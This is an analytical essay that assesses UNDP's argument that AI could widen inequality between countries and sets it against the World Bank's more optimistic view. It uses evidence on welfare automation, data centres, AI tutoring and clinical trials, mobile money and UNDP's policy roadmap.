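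Automation can also do serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded that welfare recipients repay their benefits, and collected A$746 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Some victims died by suicide. An Australian professional body's ethics committee concluded that even a correct calculation can be "unfair and illegal" if officials apply it without allowing for errors. The scheme is therefore better evidence of the dangers of careless automation than of advanced AI.

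In the Indian state of Telangana, an automated system called Samagra Vedika checked who was eligible for benefits. During the pandemic, it reportedly excluded some people by mistake, and some poor households had no way to challenge the decision. Neither the state nor the company that owns the system published its code or any verifiable evidence that it worked.

The important difference between these cases is that a royal commission investigated the Australian scheme and called it a catastrophic failure. If poorer countries generally offer fewer ways to appeal, the same mistake will do more lasting damage there, which is what UNDP means by a vulnerability gap. Two cases can't establish that, and even in Australia the commission reported only in 2023, seven years after the scheme's errors began. But a wrongly refused benefit also hurts a family more if it has no savings.

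The risk from surveillance also depends on safeguards. In 2021, South Korea's government gave a private company about 170 million facial images of citizens and foreigners for an AI immigration system, and civil rights groups challenged it in court. Aneja and colleagues worry most about countries with few checks on the government, where officials could use data from a complaints app to track critics. Some of those countries are poor, but rich autocracies can do this too, probably more effectively, so the gap is largely between political systems.

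### Foreign systems that a government can't audit

Schellekens warns in the deck that countries with weak regulation will have to rely on foreign "black box" systems that they can't audit, which will make them dependent for a long time. A full audit of a system that decides who gets a benefit would cover its training data, its error rates for different groups, and any changes the supplier has made since training. A ministry that rents the system over the internet may have access to none of this.

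A government can still learn a lot about a system without seeing its code. Officials could test it on the records of 1,000 households they know are eligible. If the system wrongly rejects 5% of households overall but 20% of those from one minority, the test will show this as long as the sample includes enough households from that minority. The ministry needs reliable records, somebody who can design the test, and a contract that allows it. A poor country may lack all three, but much of the problem comes from a shortage of skilled staff rather than the supplier's nationality.

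Buying local would not have solved the problem with Robodebt, which was a government's own scheme, or with Samagra Vedika, which nobody outside could inspect although it served an Indian state. Even regulation doesn't guarantee openness. China requires companies to list generative AI tools in a public registry, but Aneja and colleagues note that the entries don't reveal where the training data came from or how the developer reduces risks.

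Foreign ownership matters more for bargaining power. Suppose a ministry has spent five years fitting its welfare records to one company's system, and the company doubles the price. Switching to another system might cost more than paying the new price. Norway could face the same problem with an American supplier, but it can afford to pay more or to build a replacement. A ministry in Malawi may have to pay or stop the service, and the company has little to lose from losing such a small customer.

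### The forecast about data breaches

UNDP's press release supports the claim that safeguards are lagging behind with a forecast that more than 40% of AI-related data breaches worldwide "may stem from misuse of generative AI" by 2027. The forecast in Liang and colleagues' background paper covers only "cross-border misuse" of generative AI and comes from a press release by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025).

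Gartner likewise predicts that over 40% of AI-related breaches will come from improper use of generative AI "across borders". Its analyst Joerg Fritsch mostly describes accidents, such as an employee entering confidential information into an AI tool without knowing which country hosts it, though the word "misuse" makes them sound more like crimes.

UNDP's press release leaves out the cross-border part of Gartner's claim. The shortened version still follows from Gartner's, since any breach from cross-border misuse is also a breach from misuse. But it conveys very little information, because one would expect many AI-related breaches to involve misuse of AI. The omitted part is also the most relevant to UNDP's argument. Poorer countries use more foreign-hosted AI, so their data probably crosses borders more often.

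The number is also weak evidence in itself. Gartner gives no method for it in the press release, and recommends that companies buy the kind of security products it advises clients about. The share also doesn't measure how many breaches there will be. If cross-border misuse caused 40 of 100 breaches, preventing 50 of the others would raise its share to 80% while halving the total.

### Electricity and water

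Schellekens writes in the deck that data centres will use nearly three times as much electricity and twice as much water by 2030, citing the base case of the International Energy Agency (IEA). In the IEA's 2025 base case, electricity use rises from about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030. That is 2.3 times as much, so "more than double" would be more accurate, unless Schellekens is counting from an earlier year. The 2030 figure would be just under 3% of the world's electricity, and it covers all data centres, including those that stream films and store emails.

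Hu and Fang give some inconsistent regional figures in their background paper. They expect Asia and the Pacific to gain about 15 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and equate this with 8% of the region's electricity demand. Running continuously, this capacity would use about 131 TWh a year. China alone already uses more than 9,000 TWh, so the share must be below 1.5%. The 8% may be a share of something else, such as the growth in demand.

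Their water figure is misleading too. Hu and Fang write that AI could consume 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres a year by 2027, around half of what Britain consumes. But the study they cite projected how much water data centres and power stations would withdraw for AI, and power stations return most of what they withdraw to rivers. Consumption would be much lower, though it could still be a serious problem for a dry town next to a data centre.

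These costs fall mainly on the places where data centres are located. Hu and Fang note that Microsoft, Meta and Google have their headquarters outside Asia and the Pacific but run many data centres there. The host country supplies land, water and power, while much of the profit goes abroad. In 2023, Google's data centres in Finland ran on up to 97% carbon-free energy, while some in Asia ran on only 4% to 18%. A centre at 18% uses about 27 times as much fossil-fuelled electricity as one at 97% with the same total electricity use.

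Carbon dioxide from powering data centres warms the whole planet, but other harms fall on the country that hosts them. People near coal-fired power stations breathe the smoke, and households may have to pay more for electricity if the grid can't keep up. In southern Malaysia, 101 data centres applied for water, and by 2025 the national regulator had approved less than 18% of the applications because it was worried about the public supply.

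Malaysia shows that a developing country can limit the environmental damage from data centres if its regulator is strong enough to refuse projects. It is also a fairly typical host. The region's largest data centres are mainly in India, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and the poorest countries have very few because they lack reliable electricity. For now, the local environmental damage falls mostly on rich and middle-income countries, which doesn't support UNDP's thesis that AI could widen inequality between countries.

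The environmental benefits of AI may be more unequal than the costs. China Southern Power Grid used AI to raise the accuracy of its demand forecasts from 97.6% to 98.3%, which cuts the error by almost 30% and makes it easier to use wind and solar power. In Hong Kong, pilot studies of AI building management found average energy savings of over 20%. Both uses need modern equipment with many sensors. In India, about two-thirds of people are at risk of extreme floods, but only a third of those exposed have an early warning system, so many need basic warnings more than better forecasts.

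UNDP's most impressive number on climate and farming is also doubtful. Schellekens reports that digital tools in Viet Nam reach about 39 million farmers. Hu and Fang describe AI and other technologies in the Mekong Delta as supporting nearly 40 million smallholders, but fewer than 20 million people live in the delta. The figure may be a target for a larger area or a count of something other than farmers.

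Countries without data centres could still pay for them indirectly. If data centres in rich countries burn more natural gas, the price may rise for everyone who imports it, including Pakistan and Bangladesh. A rich country could cover the extra cost with AI profits that a poor importer wouldn't have. UNDP mentions rising global demand for energy and water as an indirect risk but doesn't estimate its effect on prices, which may be the main way AI's electricity use could widen the gap between countries.

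## The case that AI could narrow the gap

Poor countries are short of doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and AI can supply some of what these people know at very low cost. That is the best argument against UNDP's thesis. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Expertise is scarcest in poor countries, so a little more of it does the most good there.
2. AI makes expertise cheap.
3. Using AI takes little local capital, because the data centres can be somewhere else.
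4. AI helps less skilled workers the most.
5. Falling prices and freely downloadable models give almost everyone access.
6. So AI will raise incomes faster in poor countries than in rich ones.

UNDP grants a good deal of this, including that AI can help countries leapfrog, but Schellekens thinks the forces for divergence may dominate anyway.

The World Bank is much more hopeful in its *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Gill writes in the foreword that developing economies generally have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than richer ones.

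### Scarce expertise made cheap

AI could narrow the gap even if everyone got the same amount of it. Suppose people in a rich country see a doctor five times a year and people in a poor one see a doctor once every two years. If AI gives everyone one extra consultation a year of the same quality, the rich country goes from 5 to 6 consultations a year per person and the poor one from 0.5 to 1.5, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to 4.

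The World Bank points out that training a physician takes almost a decade, so a country that expands its medical schools today will wait years for more doctors. AI can help sooner by taking over the most expert part of a job, so that someone with less training can do the rest. It can also let a nurse do part of a specialist's work, such as screening medical images, or save a teacher time on marking.

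The Bank borrows an idea from development economics, that a technology helps most when it strengthens the weakest link. This is a good reason for optimism only if expertise is the weakest link. Say a clinic's staff can diagnose 20 patients a day and the clinic has medicine for 30. If AI doubles the diagnoses to 40, the clinic treats 30 patients instead of 20. If it has medicine for only 20, it still treats 20.

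The claim about prices is much easier to defend. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. According to the World Bank, a million tokens from a model about as good as the original ChatGPT cost $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. If a conversation with a farmer takes 3,000 tokens, its price fell from 6 cents to about a fiftieth of a cent, which is less than the phone call costs. The newest models cost more, though, and an AI agent can use millions of tokens on a single job, so heavy use is still expensive for a firm in a poor country.

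Open-weight models, which developers can download, modify and run on their own machines, push prices down further by competing with paid models. The World Bank worries that this opportunity may be closing. Open models made up 56% of newly released "notable" models in 2020 but about 40% in 2025, and Meta, which used to release its best models openly, made its recent Muse Spark proprietary.

The quality of the best open model probably matters more than how many companies release theirs, because a developer in Nairobi needs only one good model. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it will become outdated, which is a bigger problem for a bank fighting fraud than for a farm advice service.

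### Do weaker performers gain the most?

The belief that AI helps novices most comes largely from a study of customer support at an American software company. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,179 support agents as the company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled agents barely improved, probably because the AI had learned from the best agents' chats and its suggestions spread their methods to others.

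Most of these agents worked in the Philippines, so the result applies to a developing country. But AI narrowed a gap between people doing the same job for the same employer. Much of the difference in output between a Kenyan worker and a German one comes from machinery, roads, electricity and the firms they work for, and turning every beginner into an expert would not change those.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result from an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave each owner either an AI adviser they could ask for help over WhatsApp or an ordinary business guide. After several months, the adviser had made no difference to average revenue and profit. But owners who had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with it, and those who had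 been doing badly did about 8% worse. If a strong business earned $200 a month and a weak one $100, those effects would raise the ratio between them from 2 to 2.5.

Both groups asked for advice. The World Bank attributes the difference to the stronger owners being better at choosing and applying the AI's suggestions. This explanation fits both studies. A support agent gets a suggested reply to one customer's problem and can usually send it as is. A food stall owner gets ten plausible suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising, and has to know which one suits the stall. AI may help novices most when they only need to follow its advice, and experts most when the advice is hard to judge.

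If so, the argument that AI will help poorer countries catch up is weaker, because running a business is closer to what makes a country rich than answering support chats is. Evidence on larger firms is similar. According to the World Bank, the Chinese firms that benefited most from AI were already highly productive and operated in regions with good digital infrastructure, financial systems and competitive markets.

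People may be able to learn this kind of judgement. The Bank cites a recent study of more than 500 start-ups, in which entrepreneurs who heard how other businesses had used AI successfully found more uses for it in their own. Examples are easy to share, so the Kenyan result needn't be permanent.

### Tutoring in Nigeria and Ghana

The best-known trial of AI tutoring in a developing country took place in Nigeria's Edo State. De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, offered several hundred randomly chosen first-year senior secondary pupils a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Teachers guided the sessions. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

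De Simone and colleagues equate the gains from the six weeks with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure is high partly because ordinary schooling produces small gains. A gain of 0.23 can equal a year and a half only if pupils normally gain about 0.15 in a year. The comparison group didn't attend extra lessons, so some of the improvement may come from extra time on English with a teacher in the room. Pupils at all levels benefited, but girls and pupils who had started with higher marks benefited most, so this trial doesn't support the idea that weaker performers gain most either.

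Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested an AI maths tutor called Rori with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools in Ghana. Rori works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. The World Bank reports that two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a full year's extra learning, for about $5 per pupil. This trial is the more encouraging of the two for poor countries because the programme needs no computer room.

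Still, the children who most need a tutor are, for now, often the hardest for an AI tutor to help. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, and a tutor that works by text message is useless to a child who can't read. Voice tutors might get around that problem, but about a third of rural schools in the region also lack regular electricity.

### Clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI system that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the system across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by doctors who reviewed a sample of the records.

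OpenAI, whose model the system used, ran the study with Penda, which is a reason for some caution. Patients in the two groups were also about equally likely to say they felt better. This is not very surprising, because most people who visit a clinic recover regardless of what the clinician writes down, so a study needs a great many patients to detect a benefit. Still, the study did not show that fewer errors on paper led to better health.

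In a trial in Bangladesh, clinics screened nearly 40% more patients a day for eye damage from diabetes when AI read the images, the World Bank reports. That is progress if a shortage of specialists is what limits screening and the patients with eye damage can get treatment.

Good trials like these are rare. A background review for the World Bank found 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 57 of them tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and only 17 gave causal evidence on health, quality of care or efficiency.

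Tools that work in one country can also fail in another. An AI model that helped a Nigerian clinic decide on treatment kept recommending too many laboratory tests because its training reflected medicine in rich countries. A British system for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients was much less accurate when researchers tested it on Vietnamese data. An eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of the photos that nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training images. Engineers can fix these problems, but only if someone notices them and pays for the work.

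### Small AI and the World Bank's three steps

The World Bank's answer to these difficulties is "small AI", which its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. The model may be small enough to run offline on a phone, or it may be a large one in a distant data centre that people can reach by voice call or text message.

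Nuru, a phone app that works without an internet connection, identified cassava diseases from the plants' leaves better than agricultural extension officers did. In a randomized trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who used a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often. The World Bank takes the trial result from Jacaranda Health, which developed the chatbot.

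Small AI helps a health system do more with its other resources but does not replace them. An Indian app, for example, listens to people cough and correctly flags nine in ten of those who have tuberculosis. Suppose it also wrongly flags 20% of healthy people, and is used in a district of 10,000 where 100 people have the disease. It would flag 90 people with tuberculosis and 1,980 without it, and all 2,070 would need a laboratory test. That is almost 80% fewer tests than checking everyone would take, but the district would still need a laboratory that can do about two thousand tests, and medicine for the 90 patients.

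The Bank recommends that countries first adopt AI, then adapt it and only later advance it. Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION are examples of adaptation, while the United Arab Emirates built its Falcon models from scratch and India's Sarvam AI has begun to do the same.

The Bank expects most countries to benefit most from adapting existing AI models. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, but it takes local-language data, some computing power, and people who understand both the software and clinical work. These requirements weaken the claim that AI needs little local capital.

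The World Bank writes that many of the gains already visible in public services come from predictive AI, which forecasts or scores things instead of holding conversations. Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators. In Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others as much as $560. Presumably farmers who expect good rain plant more, and those who expect a drought avoid wasting money on seed. These are good uses of AI, but they are very different from a chatbot that replaces a missing doctor.

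### From a trial to a country

Even excellent trial results may imply only a modest effect on national income. Suppose a government gives every pupil a tutor as good as Rori, each pupil gains the equivalent of one extra year of school, and that year raises adult earnings by 10%. If people work for 40 years, one worker in 40 retires each year and someone who had the tutor replaces them. Average earnings then rise by about 0.25% a year until, after 40 years, everyone earns 10% more.

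That would be a very high return on $5 a pupil. It would also add meaningfully to growth, compared with the 0.65 points by which low-income countries outgrew rich ones in the 2010s. But this depends on the gains lasting into adulthood, the economy having better jobs for better-educated people, and a national programme working as well as one in 11 schools. A government that spends $50 a year on each pupil would have to increase that spending by 10%.

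It also leaves out what rich countries do in the meantime. If German pupils get equally good AI tutors and gain as much from them, the programme makes Ghana richer without narrowing its gap with Germany. German pupils may well gain less, because their teachers already do more of what the AI does. But in the Nigerian result, the pupils who were already ahead gained more, which is some reason to doubt this.

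The World Bank's own projections don't show the gap closing faster. The World Bank expects AI's productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones if jobs and adoption continue on their present course. Its most optimistic scenario for yearly potential growth in the 2020s looks like this:

| | Advanced economies | Developing economies | Developing economies' lead |
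|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.2% | 4.1% | 2.9 points |
| With AI | 3.6% | 4.9% | 1.3 points |

AI adds three times as many percentage points to annual growth in advanced economies as in developing ones, which cuts developing economies' lead in growth by more than half. These growth rates are for whole economies, not per person. If population grows one point a year faster in developing countries, their lead in the growth of income per person falls from 1.9 points to 0.3. A 20-fold ratio in income per person would then take over 200 years to halve, instead of less than 40. The average for developing economies includes China and India, so many smaller countries could stop catching up altogether.

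Even the most prominent statement of the optimistic case for AI is, by UNDP's measure, pessimistic about inequality between countries.

The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity benefits to advanced economies adopting AI much more widely. If the same share applies to growth, which is only a rough guess, equal adoption would shrink AI's extra boost to advanced economies from 1.6 points to about 0.5. Developing economies would then keep most of their lead in growth. But adoption would have to rise a long way, since the Bank reports that less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries.

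### Where the World Bank and UNDP differ

The two organizations agree on more than the titles of their publications suggest. Both treat AI as a general-purpose technology and see the Industrial Revolution as a warning. Gill notes that Britain was about four times as rich as India per person when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. Both organizations want governments to start with electricity, internet access and skills, and both favor AI that works on basic phones, which Schellekens recommends for medical triage and farm advice in countries with little capacity. The World Bank also says that without deliberate action, AI could widen gaps between countries.

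UNDP and the Bank disagree about jobs. UNDP stresses that poorer countries can do less for people who lose work, while the Bank stresses that fewer jobs in those countries are at risk. They also differ on how much it matters to own the technology. Schellekens wants neighbouring countries to pool computing power, data and models so that they depend less on a few giant companies. The Bank wants most countries to start with existing tools, though it also sees a role for shared regional computing.

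Mostly, though, the Bank and UNDP are making different comparisons. The Bank compares developing countries that use AI with the same countries without it, while UNDP compares them with rich countries. If AI affects growth as in the Bank's optimistic scenario, the Bank will be right to call it a lifeline and UNDP will also be right to call it a force for divergence. The Bank's comparison is the one that matters for somebody deciding whether a Ghanaian school should use Rori, but it doesn't measure the gap between countries, which is the subject of UNDP's title.

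### What made mobile money work

Mobile money is probably the best example of leapfrogging, and it shows what AI would have to do to narrow the gap. The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in 2007. A customer hands cash to a local shopkeeper, who credits it to the customer's phone. The customer can then send the money by phone to someone else, who collects cash from another shopkeeper. The service works on the most basic handset and doesn't require a bank account.

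Suri and Jack (2016), in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, found that at least one person used mobile money in 96% of Kenyan households. They estimated that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty.

M-Pesa's success depended on more than phones. Many Kenyans worked in cities and sent money home, often by bus or with a friend, so the service solved a problem they already had. Safaricom recruited thousands of shopkeepers to handle the cash. It also had most of the country's mobile customers, so people could usually reach whoever they wanted to pay. The central bank let the service start before writing rules for it, on condition that customers' money stayed safe in commercial banks.

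Where these conditions were missing, mobile money did much worse. In South Africa, where far more people had bank accounts, Vodacom closed its version of M-Pesa in 2016. Nigeria's regulator long kept phone companies from running mobile money services themselves, and the services spread slowly there.

AI has some of M-Pesa's advantages, because people already own phones and many badly need advice. But M-Pesa could narrow the gap between Kenya and rich countries because rich countries had little use for it. People in Germany, for example, already had bank accounts and cards. Even so, Kenya remained far poorer than Germany.

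Some uses of AI provide services that people in poorer countries lack, such as reliable weather forecasts for farmers or medical advice in villages without a clinic. German farmers already get good forecasts, so better ones in Telangana, India, narrow the gap a little. AI agents that write software are less likely to narrow it, because a company in Berlin can use them at least as well as one in Nairobi and has more work to use them for.

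## What the report tells governments to do

A government's choices can affect whether a new technology helps a poor country catch up. M-Pesa, for example, spread in Kenya partly because the central bank let it start before the rules were ready. UNDP said before the report's launch that "there is no single roadmap", and Schellekens ends the slide deck with a method governments can use to make their own national AI plans.

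### Principles, steps and deadlines

The method starts from seven principles. Three put people first: governments should judge AI by its effect on human development, design systems to be fair from the start, and give the public a collective voice in governing them. Two are about responsible innovation. Safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, so a system that denies people benefits should get far more scrutiny than a chatbot that gives bus times. AI should also be transparent and accountable. Of the remaining two, one covers sustainability and resilience, and the other covers competition and open ecosystems.

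Few people would object to any of these principles, but a principle is useful mainly when it rules something out. The principle of competition does this most clearly. In the book of background papers from UNDP (2025), Rahwan and Muthukrishna want farmers to be able to take their data from one farming app to a rival, which would rule out contracts that let one company keep the data.

The report follows its principles with five steps. First, a government decides who is responsible and what the country wants from AI. Second, it looks for "binding constraints", the obstacles that currently hold everything else back, and sets targets for removing them. Third, it invests in foundations, from electricity to skills. Fourth, it turns pilots into permanent services. Fifth, it tracks who uses those services, who can't, and how often they fail.

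Schellekens spreads the work over five years.

| Period | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| First 12 months | Expand electricity, internet and devices; set up an AI inclusion task force; start basic AI training; update rules on buying AI and controlling data |
| 1–2 years | Invest in computing power, local data centres and energy; set up bodies to govern data; put inclusion targets in national plans |
| 3–5 years | Refine and enforce regulation; extend successful pilots; secure lasting finance |

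A task force can start work within a year, but a power line to a remote district usually takes longer. The timetable also oddly puts lasting finance in the final period, although the most expensive items come in the first. Schellekens probably means that governments should begin expanding electricity in the first year and continue afterwards. If so, the timetable is little help to a finance minister deciding what to postpone.

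### Two illustrations

The plans below for Papua New Guinea and Thailand illustrate how the method might work. They are not UNDP's advice to either country. Rahwan and Muthukrishna describe Papua New Guinea as still building its digital foundations. Another background paper, by Shen Zhou and Xufeng Zhu, places Thailand among countries that use AI actively but need stronger safeguards.

| Step | Papua New Guinea | Thailand |
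|---|---|---|
| Set the frame | Bring the health, power and telecoms authorities together | Build on the national AI governance centre |
| Diagnose | Find out which clinics lack power, a phone signal or trained staff | Find out which workers and firms are losing out |
| Invest | Solar panels, phones, training for nurses | Retraining, staff who can audit AI systems |
| Build and scale | Start with clinics that are ready, then add others | Extend services that already work to more agencies |
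| Include and measure | Count patients whom the system sorts wrongly, by district and sex | Count wrong decisions and successful appeals |

Suppose Papua New Guinea wants AI to help nurses decide which patients need a doctor urgently. In this invented example, 400 of 1,000 rural clinics have reliable power, and 700 have a phone signal, including all 400 with power. An online system needs both, so it would work in 400 clinics. Extending the signal to the 300 clinics without one would not increase that number, because they also lack reliable power. Supplying reliable power to the 300 clinics that have only a signal would raise it to 700, so power is the binding constraint.

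If the AI runs offline on a phone, however, a small solar panel at each clinic may be enough, and the system could eventually reach all 1,000. Schellekens recommends offline AI for countries at this level. The choice of technology can therefore change the diagnosis. A government that first decides to buy an online system may conclude that it needs a much more expensive power grid.

Funding is likely to become a problem later. Rahwan and Muthukrishna warn that many projects start with donor funding and "flounder when that support ends". If phones, updates and training cost $500 per clinic each year, the health ministry will need $500,000 a year to support 1,000 clinics once the donor leaves. Most governments can afford that, but they must budget for it.

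Thailand has already done much of the first step. According to UNDP, Saksil Segkhonthod, an expert at a Thai government agency, said at the launch that a little-noticed AI governance "clinic" became a national centre almost overnight after ChatGPT's release. Thailand also has services worth extending, including Traffy Fondue. If Zhou and Zhu are right, Thailand is weaker at protecting people whom AI harms. They recommend programmes to help displaced workers change jobs.

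Rahwan and Muthukrishna suggest that countries could pay for retraining with a small levy on the companies that gain most from AI. Those companies would be hard to identify. If a Thai bank's costs fall by 10% in a year when it introduced AI and also closed branches, officials would have to guess how much of the saving came from AI. A levy on AI spending would be simpler, but it would discourage the adoption that Thailand needs to catch up.

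### One Laptop per Child

In the January article, Schellekens reduces the policy advice to three choices. The first is for governments to make people's skills the priority, to avoid repeating the mistake of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave schoolchildren cheap, sturdy laptops in over 40 countries. Schellekens says the laptops often went unused or misused because schools lacked trained teachers, good local content and reliable internet access.

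The best evidence comes from Peru, where a random draw gave laptops to 296 of 531 rural primary schools from 2009 and none to the other 235. According to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), an account by the researchers, the first group had almost one laptop per pupil by the end of that year. The laptops came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications. An earlier study had found no effect on academic achievement after 15 months, but teachers might need years to learn to use new technology well, so *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed the schools and their pupils for ten years.

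They still found no improvement in academic performance. Their estimates rule out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading, whereas the AI tutoring programme in Nigeria raised English scores by 0.23 in six weeks. Pupils in the laptop schools were no more likely to finish school or go to university. The share who moved up to the next grade each year fell by about 1 percentage point, though that result is barely significant after adjusting for testing several outcomes.

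The comparison schools later received some laptops too, and had about 0.4 per pupil by 2019. This makes the later results somewhat harder to interpret, but it can't explain why scores didn't improve in the first years, when hardly any pupils in the comparison schools had a laptop.

The trial supports Schellekens's warning about devices better than it supports the proposed remedy. Peru gave most teachers in the laptop schools a 40-hour course that covered using the machines for teaching. In a 2013 survey of 140 schools, about 63% of teachers in laptop schools reported training, compared with 28% elsewhere. But the teachers in laptop schools had no better digital skills, and they used the laptops little in class. The trial didn't include schools with much better training, so it can't show whether that would have made the laptops worthwhile.

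Pupils became better at using the laptops, though not at maths or reading. The gain was 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. This slightly complicates the idea of putting skills before devices, because UNDP worries about the lack of basic digital skills and the children apparently gained some by having a device.

The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a brief on the same study, notes that successful technology programmes often combine extra teaching time with guided learning. The Nigerian programme did both. Governments may do better to start with a particular lesson or job, then buy the devices and provide the training it needs.

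UNDP's advice is inconsistent on whether infrastructure or skills should come first. Schellekens recommends providing both devices and basic AI training in the first 12 months. Muthukrishna told the launch audience to build the basic infrastructure "and then think about these soft elements", although the aim was "people first and technology alongside". Zhou and Zhu treat infrastructure and skills as complements, which seems right, since a trained nurse without a phone can't use AI.

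Training enough people would take a large effort. The AI Ready ASEAN initiative aims to teach essential AI skills to 5.5 million people in Southeast Asia, less than 1% of the region's population.

### Shared computing and language models

Schellekens's second choice is for neighbouring countries to treat computing power, data and AI models as regional public goods. The examples are an AI research cloud shared by the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and a joint South Asian project to build models for local languages.

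Economists call something a "public good" if one person can use it without leaving less for others. An open language model fits this definition well, because once a good one exists for Bengali, people in both India and Bangladesh can download it. Computing power doesn't fit, because a Lao laboratory has to wait while a Thai one uses a chip. A shared cloud therefore needs rules about who gets to use it. Without them, most of the computing time might go to Singapore and Malaysia, which are among ASEAN's digital leaders and probably have the most projects ready to run.

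Sharing chips can still save a lot of money. Suppose ten countries each need 100 AI chips for 36 days a year. If each buys its own, they need 1,000 chips, which sit idle about 90% of the time. If they take turns, 100 chips can do all the work, and 200 would leave plenty of spare capacity for times when their needs overlap.

There are also practical obstacles. In a discussion summarized in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, Sean Seow mentioned latency, the delay while data travel to a distant computer, and data sovereignty rules, which may require data to stay in the country. Latency hardly matters when training a model over several days, but it can matter for a service that must respond immediately. Data sovereignty is less of a problem for public text than for medical records. A regional cloud is therefore better suited to training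 a Khmer language model than to analyzing Cambodian patients' scans.

Seow also suggested that users pool their demand so they can negotiate lower prices. Small countries could do this without building anything, so it might be a better first project than a shared data centre.

Some shared projects already exist. Southeast Asia's SEA-LION models come closest to what Schellekens wants for languages. For computing, India's AI mission provides 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, as public infrastructure, an approach Digital Watch compares to supplying water and electricity. But this is a national programme in a country of more than 1.4 billion people. It shows that a government can share chips among its own researchers and companies, which is much easier than getting ten governments to agree on who uses them first.

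ASEAN has had trouble with less ambitious digital plans. Its Digital Masterplan 2025 set common goals, but Zhou and Zhu note that no dedicated regional authority was responsible for carrying it out. Their more encouraging example is the Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance Network, through which Cambodia, China, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Viet Nam have worked together on outbreaks since 2001. Its purpose is narrow, and every member benefits from early warnings. A shared collection of speech recordings or crop-disease photos would also have a narrow purpose and benefit every member.

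### How to decide a country's level

The third choice is to fit each country's plan to its capacity. Schellekens divides countries into three levels of capacity. Those with lower capacity should focus on basic access and affordable services. "Transitional" countries should focus on extending successful pilots without becoming dependent on one supplier. Countries with higher capacity should strengthen their safeguards, promote competition and build tools that their neighbours can use.

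The slides give no test for deciding a country's level. Zhou and Zhu use four categories instead, based on four capacities: putting AI to use, spreading the gains through the economy, protecting people from harm, and influencing the country's long-term development. They don't publish scores or cut-offs either.

It is therefore unclear how to classify individual countries. Zhou and Zhu put Laos with Viet Nam and the Philippines, which they say have good plans but limited ability to carry them out, while Rahwan and Muthukrishna mention Laos alongside Papua New Guinea. Zhou and Zhu also say countries in Viet Nam's category have "existing social protection strengths", but Schellekens uses Viet Nam and the Philippines as examples of countries that can't afford to cushion job losses. Global Issues' *Millions of jobs at risk in Asia-Pacific as AI adoption surges* (2025) groups Viet Nam with Cambodia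 and Papua New Guinea as places where using AI matters more than developing it. Viet Nam could plausibly follow either the lower or the transitional roadmap.

A single ladder also hides important differences, as the average in the IMF's preparedness index does. A country that uses AI well but protects workers badly may end up on the same level as one that does the reverse, although the first needs unemployment insurance and the second needs better internet access. Any national rating may mislead in large countries, so Zhou and Zhu spread China's provinces across all their categories, with the richest coastal cities at the top.

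Diagnosing particular obstacles would be more useful than arguing about levels. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* describes the agency's AI Landscape Assessments, which do something like this. The one for Malawi covered data management, skills, computing power and safe testing. These are sensible headings, but a government with little money also needs to know which to tackle first.

### Costs and conflicts

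Neither Schellekens's policy slides nor Rahwan and Muthukrishna's 12 recommendations include costs. Rahwan and Muthukrishna do list possible payers, including donors, development banks, private partners and users. Zhou and Zhu write that the infrastructure will require "innovative funding models that thus far have proved elusive".

Whether UNDP's advice would narrow the gap depends partly on who pays. If every country spent 0.5% of its income on AI foundations, one with an average income of $50,000 would spend $250 per person and one with $1,000 would spend $5. Teachers and trainers cost less in the poorer country, but chips and satellite links don't. The gap could therefore widen even if every government followed the advice equally well. To narrow it, poorer countries need outside money, or shared tools that help them more than they help richer ones.

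Some of the priorities also conflict. Schellekens wants governments to update their data sovereignty laws in the first year and then cooperate regionally on computing. If the new laws keep data inside the country, they could make a shared regional cloud much less useful. Neighbours should probably agree on what data they will share before each writes its own law.

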